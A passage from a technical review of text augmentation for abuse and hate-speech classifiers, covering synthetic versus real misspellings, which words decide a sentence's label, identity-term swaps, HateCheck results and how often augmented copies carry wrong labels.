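Training on swapped letters made the model robust to swapped letters but did not help it handle real misspellings. Only training on real misspellings did that, and the result somewhat overstates the benefit. The German collection covered just 1,344 words, with about 2.5 misspellings each, and Belinkov and Bisk used it for both training and testing, so the model could have memorized many of the misspellings.

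In a hand-checked sample of about 40 of the real errors, about 34% followed the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% left letters out. The artificial noise included neither type.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) got a better result by adding drops and insertions. During training, each word had a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance each of a drop, insertion, substitution or swap. Their program drew new errors on each pass through the data. On German text with as many real misspellings as possible, BLEU rose from 12.49 to 23.34, while on clean text it fell only from 34.20 to 33.53. Without drops, the score on misspelled text was only 14.96, which fits Belinkov and Bisk's finding that people often leave letters out.

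The gain shrank to 0.22 points when only 2.4% of the words were misspelled. On Reddit posts, translation from French improved by half a point, but translation into French got worse by half a point. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that unusual spellings in these posts are often abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique", which a few random letter edits are unlikely to produce. This is discouraging for abuse detection, which also deals with social media posts.

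Later work has made artificial typos more realistic. For English, volunteers judged 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural on average, against 4.8 when the program ignored the keyboard layout. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 729,755 real Korean input errors and found that five artificial types covered 96.2% of them. But a program can produce the right types of error in the wrong words or proportions. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) uses MulTypo but says its typos are not meant to represent natural writing. Artificial typos are therefore reasonable training data for slips of the finger, provided they include dropped and inserted characters. The evidence that they help with phonetic or deliberate misspellings is much weaker.

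### Recognising the word first

Developers can also repair the misspellings before the text reaches the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues compared this with training on misspellings, using BERT and film reviews. For each test review, they tried every permitted one-letter edit until one produced a wrong prediction. The last column shows how many reviews BERT still classified correctly after this search.

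| Defence | Accuracy on unedited reviews | Accuracy after the worst one-letter edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% |
| Training on randomly misspelled copies | 90.2% | 41.0% |
| Training on misspellings that fool the classifier | 89.6% | 47.0% |
| Off-the-shelf spelling corrector | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Word recogniser | 88.3% | 75.0% |

Training on random misspellings made BERT slightly more vulnerable, but the test is extremely severe. A review can be edited in hundreds of ways, and the model fails if any one of those edits causes an error, while each training copy contains only one edit. The result shows that misspelled copies are a poor defence against an attacker who can keep trying, but not that they fail against ordinary typos.

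The word recogniser is a small network that predicts the intended word from the misspelled word's first and last letters, the unordered letters between them, and the surrounding words. Pruthi and colleagues trained it to restore film reviews that they had misspelled, which requires no sentiment labels. When the recogniser can't identify a word, the best-scoring version replaces that word with "a" so that an attacker can't use odd spellings to influence the classifier's prediction.

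On a paraphrase task, this substitution lowered BERT's accuracy on unedited text from 89% to 84%, because the recogniser also replaced correctly spelled names. In abuse detection, it could delete a key word. If "nitwit" were not among the 10,000 words in the recogniser's main vocabulary, "You nitwit" would become "You a". Another version avoids this problem by passing unknown words through unchanged, but it scored only 68.0% against the worst edits. Sperduti and Moreo add that correcting spelling can remove dialect features that matter for some tasks.

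### Misspellings and current models

Typos are less of a problem for many current models. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) summarizes earlier tests in which GPT-4 was nearly as resilient as humans. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models and found that typos generally lowered performance, though how much depended on the task. At a typo rate of 10%, the Qwen models were almost as good as before at judging whether one sentence follows from another, while mathematical reasoning declined more. The models also handled MulTypo's errors better than less realistic ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen similar human typos in pretraining. If so, training on misspelled copies would help them less.

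Training on noise still helps when the input is noisy enough. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on noisy film reviews. Its accuracy improved by 5%, 6% and 19% at noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, with no change on clean text. A smaller Qwen model gained 13% on news topics at a noise rate of 30%. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) found that code-writing models gained the most robustness from character-level and mixed noise.

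Misspelled copies do not necessarily raise accuracy on clean text, and Mou and Lee found that character swaps did not help their hate-speech classifier there. Developers who add misspelled copies to handle noisy posts should misspell harmless examples as well as abusive ones. If they misspell only the abusive examples, typos become more common in that class, and the classifier could learn to treat bad spelling as a sign of abuse even though every copy has the correct label.

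## Which words decide whether a sentence is abusive

Misspelling a word usually preserves the sentence's meaning, but replacing or deleting it often doesn't. Anyone who makes those edits needs to know which words to leave alone. Whether a word matters depends on the rest of the sentence and on the rule the annotators follow, so a list of insults isn't enough.

### What makes a word a key word

Under a given labelling rule, a word is a key word in a sentence if deleting it, or replacing it with something the program might produce, changes the sentence's correct label. The definition has to include the program's possible replacements because some replacement can make almost any sentence abusive. For example, replacing "plumber" with "liar" turns "My uncle is a plumber" into an insult. No dictionary lists "liar" as a synonym of "plumber", so a program that uses dictionary synonyms can safely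 replace "plumber". A masked-word model might well produce "liar", so "plumber" is a key word for a program that uses one.

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a word can matter to a classifier. Necessity is how often replacing the word changes the prediction. Sufficiency is how often the prediction stays the same when other words change but the word is kept. In "I hate women", the word "women" should have high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should have low sufficiency, because mentioning women is not hateful in itself. The same distinction applies to correct labels. Lists of abusive words contain words that are nearly sufficient, but an augmentation program has to leave the necessary words unchanged, including harmless ones like "women".

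Which words are necessary depends on the labelling rule. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite of test sentences for hate-speech classifiers, counts abuse as hate only if it targets a protected group, or people for belonging to one. It defines protected groups by characteristics such as race, religion, disability and sex. Under this rule, "Immigrants are nitwits" is hateful and "Plumbers are nitwits" is not, so "immigrants" is a key word. Under a rule that counts every insult as abuse, both sentences are abusive, so replacing "immigrants" with "plumbers" does not change the label. In "My cousin is a turnip", "turnip" is a key word under the broad rule but not under HateCheck's, because the sentence is not hateful with or without it.

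Researchers disagree about what counts as hate speech. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) collected 20 definitions and broke them down into 14 elements. Nearly all the definitions mention a target and some kind of problematic content, but only some mention implicit hate. A developer therefore has to choose a definition before looking for the words that make a sentence abusive, and may have to repeat the search when merging data sets that use different definitions.

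### From plain insults to sentences without a key word

Insults like "turnip" are the simplest case. Threats are similar, but the key word is a verb. WordNet lists "film" as a synonym of "shoot", so synonym replacement can turn the threat "I will shoot you at noon" into "I will film you at noon", which describes an appointment.

Negation words such as "no" and "not" may look unimportant, but they can decide whether a sentence is abusive. HateCheck includes the harmless sentence "No Muslim deserves to die", which becomes hateful if a program deletes "No". Deleting "not" from a statement that a group's lives "do not matter" has the opposite effect. A program that protects only the words on a list of insults and threats could still delete either word.

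The target of a remark can matter as much as its hostility. "I hate Mondays" is harmless, but replacing "Mondays" with the name of a protected group makes it hateful. That replacement would never come from a dictionary, but it might come from a masked-word model, because people write about hating many things and nothing else in the sentence shows that the missing word is a day.

People who object to abuse often repeat it. Another HateCheck sentence, "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting", is counter-speech, a reply that challenges hate. Changing "stop" to "keep" makes the sentence encourage the abuse. Changing "disgusting" to "kind" instead also makes it hostile, even though this removes the only insulting word.

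The label of a sentence containing a reclaimed term depends on who is speaking. Members of a targeted group sometimes use an insult for themselves, as the gardeners in the earlier example call each other turnips. "We turnips won again" is cheerful, while "You turnips won again" could be a sneer. The pronoun is the key word in these sentences, but often nothing in the text shows whether the writer belongs to the group.

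Some abuse contains no hostile word. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "They are good at making money", which readers may find toxic if "Jews" replaces "They", because it then repeats a stereotype. Classifiers often miss such abuse. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in *Lost in Moderation* (2025). One of them, Google's Perspective, missed 75.4% of the toxic statements in a mostly implicit data set, compared with 20.9% in a more explicit one.

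The deciding words can also lie outside the sentence. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) studied tweets that annotators had labelled first alone and then with up to five earlier tweets from the conversation. The majority label changed for 12% of the tweets, and 81% of the changes were from toxic to non-toxic. One of the researchers reviewed all 1,070 changes and judged that context had mattered in 55% of them. The others came from mistakes in one of the two rounds or from tweets that remained unclear. By that count, about 7% of the tweets needed context, and analysing the sentence alone could not reliably find the reason for their labels.

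### Words that matter together

In "I hate women", "hate" and "women" are both necessary, so changing either can make the label wrong. In "You are a turnip and a nitwit", replacing one insult leaves the other, so the label can become wrong only if both are replaced. At its recommended settings, EDA replaces only one word in this seven-word sentence, so it can't remove both insults. At α = 0.3 it tries to replace two, and it would replace both insults if its dictionary had synonyms for them, because they are the only words that aren't stop words.

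Song and colleagues make the same point with a review that calls a film "interesting and important". Replacing only "interesting" with "boring" makes the review mixed rather than negative, so their program searches for groups of words. A trained classifier first supplies a short list of influential words. The program replaces these with antonyms, or with a blank where no antonym exists, and measures how much the classifier's output changes. It keeps the two most influential words, tries adding each of the others, and repeats this until the groups contain three words. This finds pairs that a word-by-word search would miss, but replacing words with antonyms works better for film reviews than for insults, since an insult such as "turnip" has no antonym.

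### Finding key words by counting

Reading every sentence for key words would cost about as much as labelling new examples, so developers look for automatic methods. The simplest is to find words that are common in one class and rare in the others. Guo, Han and Huang (2022), in *Selective Text Augmentation with Word Roles for Low-Resource Text Classification*, use the weighted log-likelihood ratio:

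score(w, y) = p(w|y) × log[p(w|y) / p(w|not y)]

Here p(w|y) is the frequency of the word w in texts of class y, and p(w|not y) is its frequency in all other texts. With natural logarithms, a word with a frequency of 0.02 in abusive posts and 0.001 elsewhere scores 0.02 × log(20), or about 0.060. A word with frequencies of 0.03 and 0.025 scores only about 0.005, although it is more common in abusive posts than the first word.

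The first factor keeps very rare words from dominating the ranking, but it also gives rare insults low scores. If "nitwit" has a frequency of 0.001 in abusive posts and 0.0001 elsewhere, it scores about 0.002, less than half the score of the common word that barely separates the classes. If "nitwit" never appears outside abusive posts, the formula divides by zero, so the developer has to replace the zero with a small number. Words like "not" score close to zero when they are equally common in both classes, even though they can reverse the label of a sentence.

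A word's high score can also be an accident of the data set. Guo, Han and Huang (2021), in *What Have Been Learned & What Should Be Learned?*, trained a BERT classifier on Chinese news and academic texts, and it reached 98.92% accuracy. Inserting the word "team" into a sentence about education changed the classifier's prediction to "sport", because "team" was common in the sports texts and rare elsewhere. Abuse data can be even more lopsided. Hartmann and colleagues cite a set of tweets in which one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and one author wrote 90% of the racist ones. In such a set, harmless words that one author uses often could score as highly as the insults.

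### Closeness to the class name and the four word roles

A developer can also compare each word's vector with the vector for the class name. Guo and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The similarity doesn't depend on how often a word appears in the training set, so this method can identify a relevant word that appears only once.

Combining this measure with the log-likelihood ratio gives four word roles. The examples come from 100 newsgroup documents, with "electronics" as the class:

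| Role | Association with the class | Similarity to its name | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | high | high | "transistor", "circuit" |
| Venture | high | low | "signature", "sufficient" |
| Bonus | low | high | "Computer", "systems" |
| Trivial | low | low | "had", "were" |

Gold words are the ones a classifier should rely on. Venture words may carry extra information about the class, but they may also be linked to it only by accident, like "team". Guo and colleagues use these roles to choose which words their own augmentation program may edit, and the program never replaces or deletes Gold words.

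The roles suit topics better than abuse. "Transistor" is about electronics, but the vector for an insult like "turnip" is probably closer to "carrot" than to "abusive". If many abusive posts in the training set use "turnip" as an insult, it becomes a Venture word, and if only one does, it is likely to be Trivial. "Not" would usually be Trivial too. "Insulting" and "hurtful" are close in meaning to "abusive", yet people often use them to object to abuse. The method could therefore leave insults open to editing while protecting words from counter-speech. Guo and colleagues tested the method on topics and sentiment, where the class names describe the content more directly.

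### Removing a word and watching the output

The third method is to remove a word and measure how much a trained classifier's output changes. Unlike counting, it accounts for the rest of the sentence, so it can in principle show that "No" matters in one sentence and not in another.

Balkır and colleagues explain why the result depends on how the program removes the word. Deletion often leaves a broken sentence unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the sentence is odd rather than because the word was important. A blank causes a similar problem, since blanks appear in BERT's pretraining but not in its fine-tuning. Filling the gap with BERT's suggestions is no better, because BERT predicts the original word about half the time, which makes predictable words look unimportant. Balkır and colleagues instead fill gaps of varying length using a language model fine-tuned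 on neutral text, so that the new words don't add hostility.

Even with perfect replacements, the method finds the words that affect the classifier's output, which may not be the words that determine the correct label. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, trained a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. With that classifier, the method would pick out "gay" as a key word, even though the sentence is harmless with either word. It would also miss "No" in "No Muslim deserves to die" if the classifier ignored negation. The method therefore needs a good classifier, which developers who turn to augmentation usually don't have yet.

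### Swapping identity terms

The example from Garg and colleagues is part of a dispute about whether identity terms, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "women", should count as key words. Classifiers learn to treat some of these terms as signs of abuse because they appear so often in abusive training examples. Fairness researchers try to prevent this by requiring almost the same output after a swap:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

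Here f(x) is the classifier's output for a sentence x, x′ is the same sentence with a different identity term, and ε is the largest difference allowed.

Garg and colleagues compared three ways to achieve this. Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. Counterfactual augmentation adds swapped copies to the training set with the original's label, so it relies on inherited labels just as EDA does. Counterfactual logit pairing adds a penalty during training:

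loss = J(f(x), y) + λ |g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the ordinary training loss for the label y, g is the classifier's raw score before it becomes a probability, and λ controls how strong the penalty is. The last column below shows the average difference in output after a swap in short, non-toxic forum comments.

| Method | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
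| None | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.140 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Swapped copies | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.127 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

Training on swapped copies helped very little, and blindness made both sentences look toxic. Logit pairing worked best, with almost no change in overall performance. But for identity terms that weren't swapped in training, it reduced the average difference only from 0.091 to 0.076. *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2022) addresses that weakness by using word vectors to build a longer list of terms to swap.

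The correct label stays the same when one group term replaces another in a plain statement such as "Some people are gay". It also stays the same when other words express the hostility and the labeling rule protects both groups. For example, "I hate Muslims" and "I hate immigrants" are both hateful under HateCheck's rule. Mou and Lee rely on this when they apply logit pairing to hate speech, swapping terms such as "lesbian" and "homosexual", assuming that both groups deserve the same respect.

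A swap can change the label when the identity term is what makes the sentence insulting. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", which people use as an insult, and "That's so straight", which is not a common one. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Stereotypes also create them, as in the sentence about making money. So do fixed phrases such as "black power", which becomes the racist slogan "white power" when one word is swapped. Under a rule like HateCheck's, the label also changes whenever a program swaps a protected group for an unprotected one, such as plumbers.

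Garg and colleagues expected asymmetric pairs to be rarer among non-toxic comments, so they also tried applying the penalty only to those. The classifier still treated the different identity terms alike in toxic comments, because it had learned nearly identical vectors for them. With the full penalty at λ = 5, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught, and caught only 20 that the ordinary classifier had missed. One of the researchers judged 27 of the 83 to be asymmetric, so asymmetry explains about a third of the lost comments, and the penalty apparently weakened detection in other ways too.

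Identity terms are therefore key words in some sentences and not in others. A fairness method that assumes they never are will train the classifier on some wrong labels. Hartmann and colleagues avoided the problem in their audit by swapping terms only in neutral sentences, since hostile pairs with the same label are much harder to write.

### Near-identical sentences as a test

HateCheck tests whether classifiers respond to the words that decide whether a sentence is hateful. Röttger and colleagues wrote each harmless sentence by slightly changing a hateful one, as with "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants". An augmentation program that turned one into the other would flip the label. The suite has 3,728 sentences in 29 groups, and each group tests one kind of case. At least four of five annotators agreed with each label.

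Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the 24,783 tweets that Wei and colleagues also used, and tested it alongside Perspective. The table shows the share of sentences each model classified correctly. GROUP stands for a protected group.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Correct label | BERT | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hostility | "I hate GROUP" | hateful | 88.6% | 98.6% |
| Praise | "I love GROUP" | not hateful | 21.7% | 54.0% |
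| Negated hate | "No GROUP deserves to die" | not hateful | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| Quoted hate | "Statements like 'GROUP are scum' are deeply hurtful" | not hateful | 26.6% | 15.6% |
| Hostility to objects | "I really can't stand cauliflower" | not hateful | 87.7% | 95.4% |
| Hostility to individuals | "You make me sick" | not hateful | 27.7% | 84.6% |

Both classifiers recognised open hostility but usually misclassified sentences in which another word reversed the hostile meaning. BERT also classified most of the praise as hateful, presumably because it had learned to associate the group names with hate. It misclassified every sentence for three of the five reclaimed slurs but got nearly every sentence right for the other two, so its predictions seem to have depended only on the slur.

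Language models now do far better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models suited to labelling text in bulk. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%. By the same measure, the BERT classifier scores about 56% and Perspective about 69%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash scored lowest of the four and had trouble with quoted hate, but it still classified 84.4% of the quotations correctly.

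Changing the identity group in a sentence still causes errors. Across 325 hateful sentence patterns that apply equally to seven groups, changing only the group changed the verdict of Tencent's Hy4 Preview in 10.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% to 6.2% for the other three models. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech.

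Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the instructions. The gap for women shrank only to 6.7 points, and that change could be due to chance. The definition doesn't list immigrants, and Hy4 missed more of the hate against them once it was added. Some of the model's explanations included the fact that immigrants weren't on the list.

English results don't automatically carry over to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. It has 36,582 test sentences, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) tested models in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Among the models used without fine-tuning,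 OpenAI's o3, an older model, had the best F1 in all four languages, between 0.80 and 0.89. Gemma, an open model, overtook it in Thai and Vietnamese after fine-tuning on labelled hate speech. Across the models tested, counter-speech was the hardest kind of sentence, and negated hate was also difficult.

Some of the remaining errors in English come from the labelling rule. All four of Wang and Song's models misclassified the same 26 sentences, and 24 of these attacked individuals or unprotected targets. One was "You are human garbage", which HateCheck labels as not hateful because it names no protected group. Annotators who count personal insults as abuse would agree with the models' labels.

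## How often an edit makes the label wrong

Counting the edited copies with wrong labels requires reading them, so Jahan and colleagues checked the first 500 sentences for each augmentation method. On their cyberbullying data, word replacement made the label wrong for 3% to 5% of the copies of abusive posts and 1% to 1.5% of the copies of benign ones. Mislabeled copies resemble one another, so they can do harm even at these low rates, whereas randomly distributed errors would do little. Many are hostile-sounding sentences that have lost their insult, and among such sentences the wrong labels can outnumber the correct ones.

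### The hand checks

The table below gives the flip rates for four data sets. AskFm contains 9,998 posts from a question-and-answer site, 1,209 of them cyberbullying. HASOC contains tweets, and SST1 and MR contain film reviews. In each pair, the first figure is for abusive posts or positive reviews, and the second for benign posts or negative reviews.

| Method | AskFm | HASOC | SST1 | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
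| WordNet synonyms | 5% / 1% | 4% / 1% | 5% / 1% | 4% / 0% |
| FastText word vectors | 3% / 1% | 3.2% / 0% | 3.5% / 0.5% | 3% / 1% |
| Masked-word model | 5% / 1.5% | 5% / 1% | 5% / 1% | 5% / 2% |
| Back-translation | 1.5% / 0% | 1% / 1% | 2% / 0.5% | 1% / 0% |
| GPT-3 | 0% / 0% | 0.2% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

WordNet and the masked-word model flipped the most labels. Back-translation flipped far fewer, and GPT-3 flipped almost none. GPT-3 had an advantage because its prompt included each post's label and a request for copies that matched it.

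In one AskFm post, a user asks whether it makes someone mad that a group of people "hate you on myspace". The masked-word model changed "hate" to "love", but the copy kept the label "cyberbullying". Back-translation dropped "gay" from "Wait gay, why didn't you tell him that?", which left an ordinary question.

The example for FastText looks like the result of a programming error. The program seems to have replaced every "u" with "on-farm", so "your" became "yoon-farmr" and "dumb" became "don-farmmb". Some of FastText's flips may come from this bug rather than from the word vectors.

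These rates fit the earlier estimates of how often a copy changes a key word. The WordNet program replaced the words of a post in turn, so in a ten-word post with one key word, roughly one copy in ten changes the key word. If 5% of all copies end up with a wrong label, about half of the changes to the key word make the label wrong. This estimate is rough because posts differ in length and some words have more synonyms than others.

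### How reliable the rates are

The rates in the study's abstract don't match those in its table of hand checks. The abstract gives "over 6%" for the masked-word model, but the highest rate in the table is 5%. For back-translation, the abstract gives 0.3% to 1.5%, while the table's rates range from 0% to 2%. The abstract's figures match a separate AskFm table in which Jahan and colleagues tested a similarity filter, so they probably come from there. A summary table gives 3.18% for the masked-word model, the plain average of its eight rates. All these sets of figures rank the four older methods in the same order.

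The sample is a bigger problem, because Jahan and colleagues do not report how many of the 500 sentences came from abusive posts. If all 500 did, a measured flip rate of 5% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4% to 7.3%. If the sample had the same mix as AskFm, only about 60 would have come from abusive posts, and the same 5% rate, or three flips, would have an interval of about 2% to 14%.

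WordNet produced 623,000 sentences from about 10,000 AskFm posts, or roughly 62 per post. If "the first 500" copies that the checkers read were the first 500 the program made, they came from only eight or nine posts.

People also disagree about what is abusive. For *Digital Guardians* (2025), four experienced annotators relabelled 91 reader comments from German online newspapers. Each changed between 16 and 26 of the labels, and all four agreed that five labels were wrong. In *PersonaHate* (2026), three people judged each of 400 samples for hate speech. Agreement between pairs of judges averaged 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

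Comparing a copy with its original is probably easier than labelling a post from scratch, because the checker only has to notice whether the edit changed something that affects the label. But two checkers could easily disagree about a borderline copy such as "Ignore her, she is a total beginner", so the gap between FastText's 3% and WordNet's 5% could be due to the checkers or to chance. The difference between abusive and benign posts is harder to explain that way, because it appears with all three word-replacement methods and in both abuse data sets.

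### Why copies of abusive posts flip more often

A sentence is often abusive because of only one or two words, and replacing them can make it harmless. A benign sentence becomes abusive only if the edit adds something hostile or removes a negation. Replacing ordinary words with synonyms rarely adds anything hostile, because few of those synonyms are insults.

Word-level edits occasionally make the label wrong. Leite, Scarton and Silva (2023), in *Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks*, give the example of a tweet that promised to "love you forever" in return for a link. WordNet replaced "love" with a swear word for sex and "me" with "pine tree state", the nickname of Maine, whose postal abbreviation is ME.

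None of the methods that Jahan and colleagues checked deletes words at random, and a dictionary rarely lists a replacement for "not", so most negations stayed in the text. A masked-word model can replace any word, including "not", and it had the highest or joint highest flip rate for benign posts and negative reviews in all four data sets. EDA's flip rate for benign posts would probably be higher than the rate in the WordNet row, because its random deletion can remove "not".

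HASOC mostly supports this explanation. Word replacement flipped 3.2% to 5% of the abusive copies and at most 1% of the benign ones. Back-translation flipped 1% of each, but at such low rates chance could easily hide a difference.

Positive film reviews flipped about as often as abusive posts, and negative reviews about as rarely as benign posts. The explanation for the abusive posts does not account for this gap, because a negative review can depend on "dull" just as much as a positive one depends on "fantastic".

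Edits may reverse praise more easily than criticism. One positive review calls a film average "but not a waste of time". Back-translation through Hindi turned this into "but don't waste time", which reads as a warning. A clumsy replacement might also make praise sound sarcastic, but a negative review still sounds negative when the wording is clumsy. The gap in the abuse data may have more than one cause.

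### The plot in the EDA paper

Wei and Zou tried to answer the same question without reading the copies. They trained a network without augmentation to tell the pros from the cons in product reviews. They then made nine EDA copies of each test sentence, ran the originals and copies through the network, and plotted the vectors from its last dense layer in two dimensions using t-SNE. The copies lay close to their originals, so they concluded that most of the copies had kept their correct labels.

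The plot can't establish this, because the network determines where the points lie. Its last layer keeps mainly the information used to classify the sentence. If the network ignores "not", then "The battery is not good" will lie next to "The battery is good", although one is a con and the other a pro. Two points may therefore lie close together because the label has stayed the same or because the network failed to detect that it changed.

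BERT missed the earlier change from "difference" to "sameness" in this way. A plot of its vectors would probably make that edit look harmless.

A plot is also too coarse to measure flip rates this low. If 3% of the copies had flipped, only 3 points in 100 would be out of place, and they would be hard to spot. The plot is still useful for showing that the network did not treat most EDA copies as unusual.

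### Changes in a classifier's verdict

Leite and colleagues counted how often an edit changed a classifier's prediction. They trained five BERT-type models on two data sets of text that people had labelled for offensive or abusive language, and applied the models to unlabelled tweets before and after editing. Replacing 30% of the words with WordNet synonyms changed the predicted class of 23.5% of the tweets, averaged over the models and data sets.

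This is nearly five times the highest rate in the hand checks, but it measures how often f(t(x)) differs from f(x), whereas a label flip requires O(t(x)) to differ from O(x). Leite and colleagues say that the true class may have stayed the same in most cases. They knew of no data set that people had labelled for offence both before and after augmentation.

In one of their examples, swapping words turned "I HATE ALL OF YOU" into "ALL I HATE OF YOU". A classifier no longer marked the sentence as offensive, though readers would still recognise the hostility. Another swap turned "Man that is terrible" into "That man is terrible", which changes the meaning from a remark about a situation to one about a person.

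The totals for the different methods also suggest that the classifiers were simply unstable. Swapping neighbouring words changed 23.3% of the predictions and back-translation changed 23.8%, almost the same share as synonym replacement. But in the hand checks, back-translation flipped far fewer labels than synonym replacement.

The changes also differ in direction. Of those caused by synonyms, 48.7% were from benign to offensive and 51.3% from offensive to benign. If the tweets were evenly split between the two predicted classes, about 23% of the benign predictions and 24% of the offensive ones changed. In the hand checks, the ratio between the two directions was about five to one for WordNet on AskFm.

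The true flip rate could also be higher than 23.5%, because a classifier can miss real flips. Replacing 30% of the words does more damage than replacing one, so the true rate for such heavy editing could be well above 5%.

### From flip rates to label noise

Suppose a developer has 1,000 abusive and 1,000 benign sentences and makes four copies of each. At WordNet's AskFm rates of 5% and 1%, the training set gains these copies:

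| | Label "abusive" | Label "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly abusive | 3,800 | 40 |
| Truly benign | 200 | 3,960 |

In total, 240 of the 8,000 copies (3%) have the wrong label. Five in six of these errors are benign copies labeled "abusive".

A short calculation shows what this does to a classifier that learns from the copies. Let η be the probability that a text is truly abusive, given its words, and let η′ be the probability that its training label is "abusive". Let r1 be the share of truly abusive texts with the label "benign", and r0 the share of truly benign texts with the label "abusive". A text can get the label "abusive" in two ways. Either it is abusive and its label is correct, or it is benign and its label is wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives:

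η′ = (1 − r1)η + r0(1 − η) = (1 − r1 − r0)η + r0

This is a standard result, which also appears in *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020). With correct labels, the best rule is to flag a text when η is at least 1/2. A classifier that has learned the noisy labels perfectly flags a text when η′ is at least 1/2, which means:

η ≥ (1/2 − r0) / (1 − r1 − r0)

The flip rates are based on each text's true class before editing, while r1 and r0 are based on its true class after editing. From the table, r0 is 200/4,160, or 4.8%, and r1 is 40/3,840, or 1.0%. This puts the threshold at (0.5 − 0.048)/(1 − 0.010 − 0.048), or 0.48. The classifier flags slightly too many texts, but its decisions change only for those whose true probability of being abusive is between 0.48 and 0.50. Adding the 2,000 correctly labelled originals leaves the threshold at about 0.48.

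Developers often augment only the rare class. With 5,000 benign sentences, 1,000 abusive ones and four copies of each abusive one, r0 is 200/5,200, r1 is zero and the threshold is again 0.48. Even if the flip rates were five times as high, at 25% and 5%, the threshold for the balanced set would be 0.40.

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that the threshold does not move if r1 and r0 are equal and below one half. If they are unequal but add up to less than 1, η′ still rises with η, so the noise doesn't change which of two texts ranks as more likely to be abusive. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on sorting telescope signals, concludes that the only difficulty in that case is finding the right threshold.

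The calculation assumes that the classifier can learn η′ accurately, but some classifiers can't. In a simulation for *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) flipped 30% of the labels at random in data where one class was nine times as common as the other. As the training set grew, two types of classifier came close to the lowest possible error rate, but a third, linear discriminant analysis, stayed clearly above it.

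### Where the wrong labels gather

The calculation also assumes that every benign text is equally likely to get a wrong label, which isn't true of augmentation. A copy of a weather report will almost never be labeled "abusive", but "Ignore her, she is a total stranger" could easily be, because it may be an edited insult that kept its label.

Suppose 30 of the 200 wrongly labelled benign copies consist of "she is a total" followed by a harmless noun. People rarely write such sentences, so the training set might contain only ten others, all correctly labelled. Among these 40 sentences, r0 = 30/40 = 0.75. For a sentence that everyone would call harmless, η is zero, so the formula gives η′ = r0 = 0.75. A classifier that has learned the labels well will flag the sentence as abusive.

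The average doesn't show this, because r0 is still 4.8% over all the truly benign copies, compared with 4.1% over those outside this small group. The formula still holds as long as r1 and r0 are the rates for the kind of sentence in question.

It takes fewer wrong labels to reverse the verdict on a borderline sentence. If 40% of annotators would call "Ignore her, she is a total beginner" abusive, then η is 0.4 and the sentence should count as benign. With r1 at zero, the verdict reverses once r0 reaches (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or one in six. Cannings and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the error rates can vary from text to text and the allowed imbalance between the two rates shrinks as η approaches 1/2.

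Short insults produce the copies most likely to cause such reversals. Synonym replacement can change "turnip" in every copy of "You are a turnip", so one original can produce 16 copies without the insult. If the replacements are harmless, all 16 train the classifier to label "You are a" followed by a harmless noun as abuse.

HateCheck tests classifiers on praise such as "I love GROUP", which BERT usually misclassified as hateful. A masked-word model that changes "hate" to "love" but keeps the label "hateful" would produce training examples that teach the same mistake. Augmentation did not cause BERT's errors, because Röttger and colleagues did not use it.

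### Can networks ignore the wrong labels?

Wei and Zou admit that EDA can create mislabelled data. They respond by quoting the title of a paper by Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. In that paper, a network learned to read handwritten digits with more than 90% accuracy although the training set contained 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Another network classified small photographs with 85% accuracy after training with ten random labels for every correct one.

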